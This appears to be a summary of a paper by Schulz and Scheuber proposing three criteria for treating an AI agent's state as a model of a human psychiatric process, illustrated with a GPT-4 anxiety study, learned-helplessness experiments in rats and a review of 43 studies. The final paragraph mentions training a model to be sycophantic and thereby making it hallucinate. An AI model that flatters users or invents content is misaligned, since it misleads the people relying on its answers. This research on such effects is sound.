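Schulz and Scheuber set three criteria for treating an AI agent's state as a model of a human psychiatric process. One is that a comparison with an identical copy of the agent shows what caused the state. Another is that researchers rule out explanations that involve no process shared with people, such as a biased judge or general damage to the model. The most important explanation to rule out is that the model is repeating what its training text says about how people behave.

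Schulz and Scheuber tested this explanation on the GPT-4 anxiety study, which had found that GPT-4's anxiety score rose after a trauma story and fell after a relaxation exercise. They asked three models from other developers to predict how a person would score after reading the same texts. All three correctly predicted the direction and approximate size of both changes. GPT-4's scores were therefore what someone familiar with the literature would expect, and the experiment can't distinguish anxiety from knowledge of how anxious people answer. To test a state trained into the weights, they propose giving the training examples as reading material to a copy of the model that hasn't had that training. If the copy behaves the same way, the training may have added nothing beyond what a description would.

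The third criterion is that the state must match one theory of the human process better than it matches rival theories, not just resemble the process. Animals that receive shocks they can't control later fail to escape shocks they could avoid. For decades, psychologists thought the animals had learned that their actions made no difference. A rival theory is that passivity is the default, and animals with control learn to suppress it. Both theories predicted the same behaviour until researchers silenced part of the prefrontal cortex in rats that could stop the shocks. Those rats later became as passive as rats that had never had control, which supported the second theory.

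Schulz and Scheuber applied the criteria to 43 studies, using a language model to rate each one. Eleven fully met the first criterion and 25 partly met it. No study of a machine trained on text had tested and ruled out the training-text explanation. Three studies compared rival theories, none conclusively, so no study met all three criteria. A second language model assigned 41 of the 43 studies to the same overall class as the first.

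They don't fault AI safety studies for ignoring the third criterion, because those studies make no claim about people. A researcher who wants to show that training a model to be sycophantic also makes it hallucinate still has to meet the first criterion and rule out measurement error, but the result doesn't have to resemble any human disorder.
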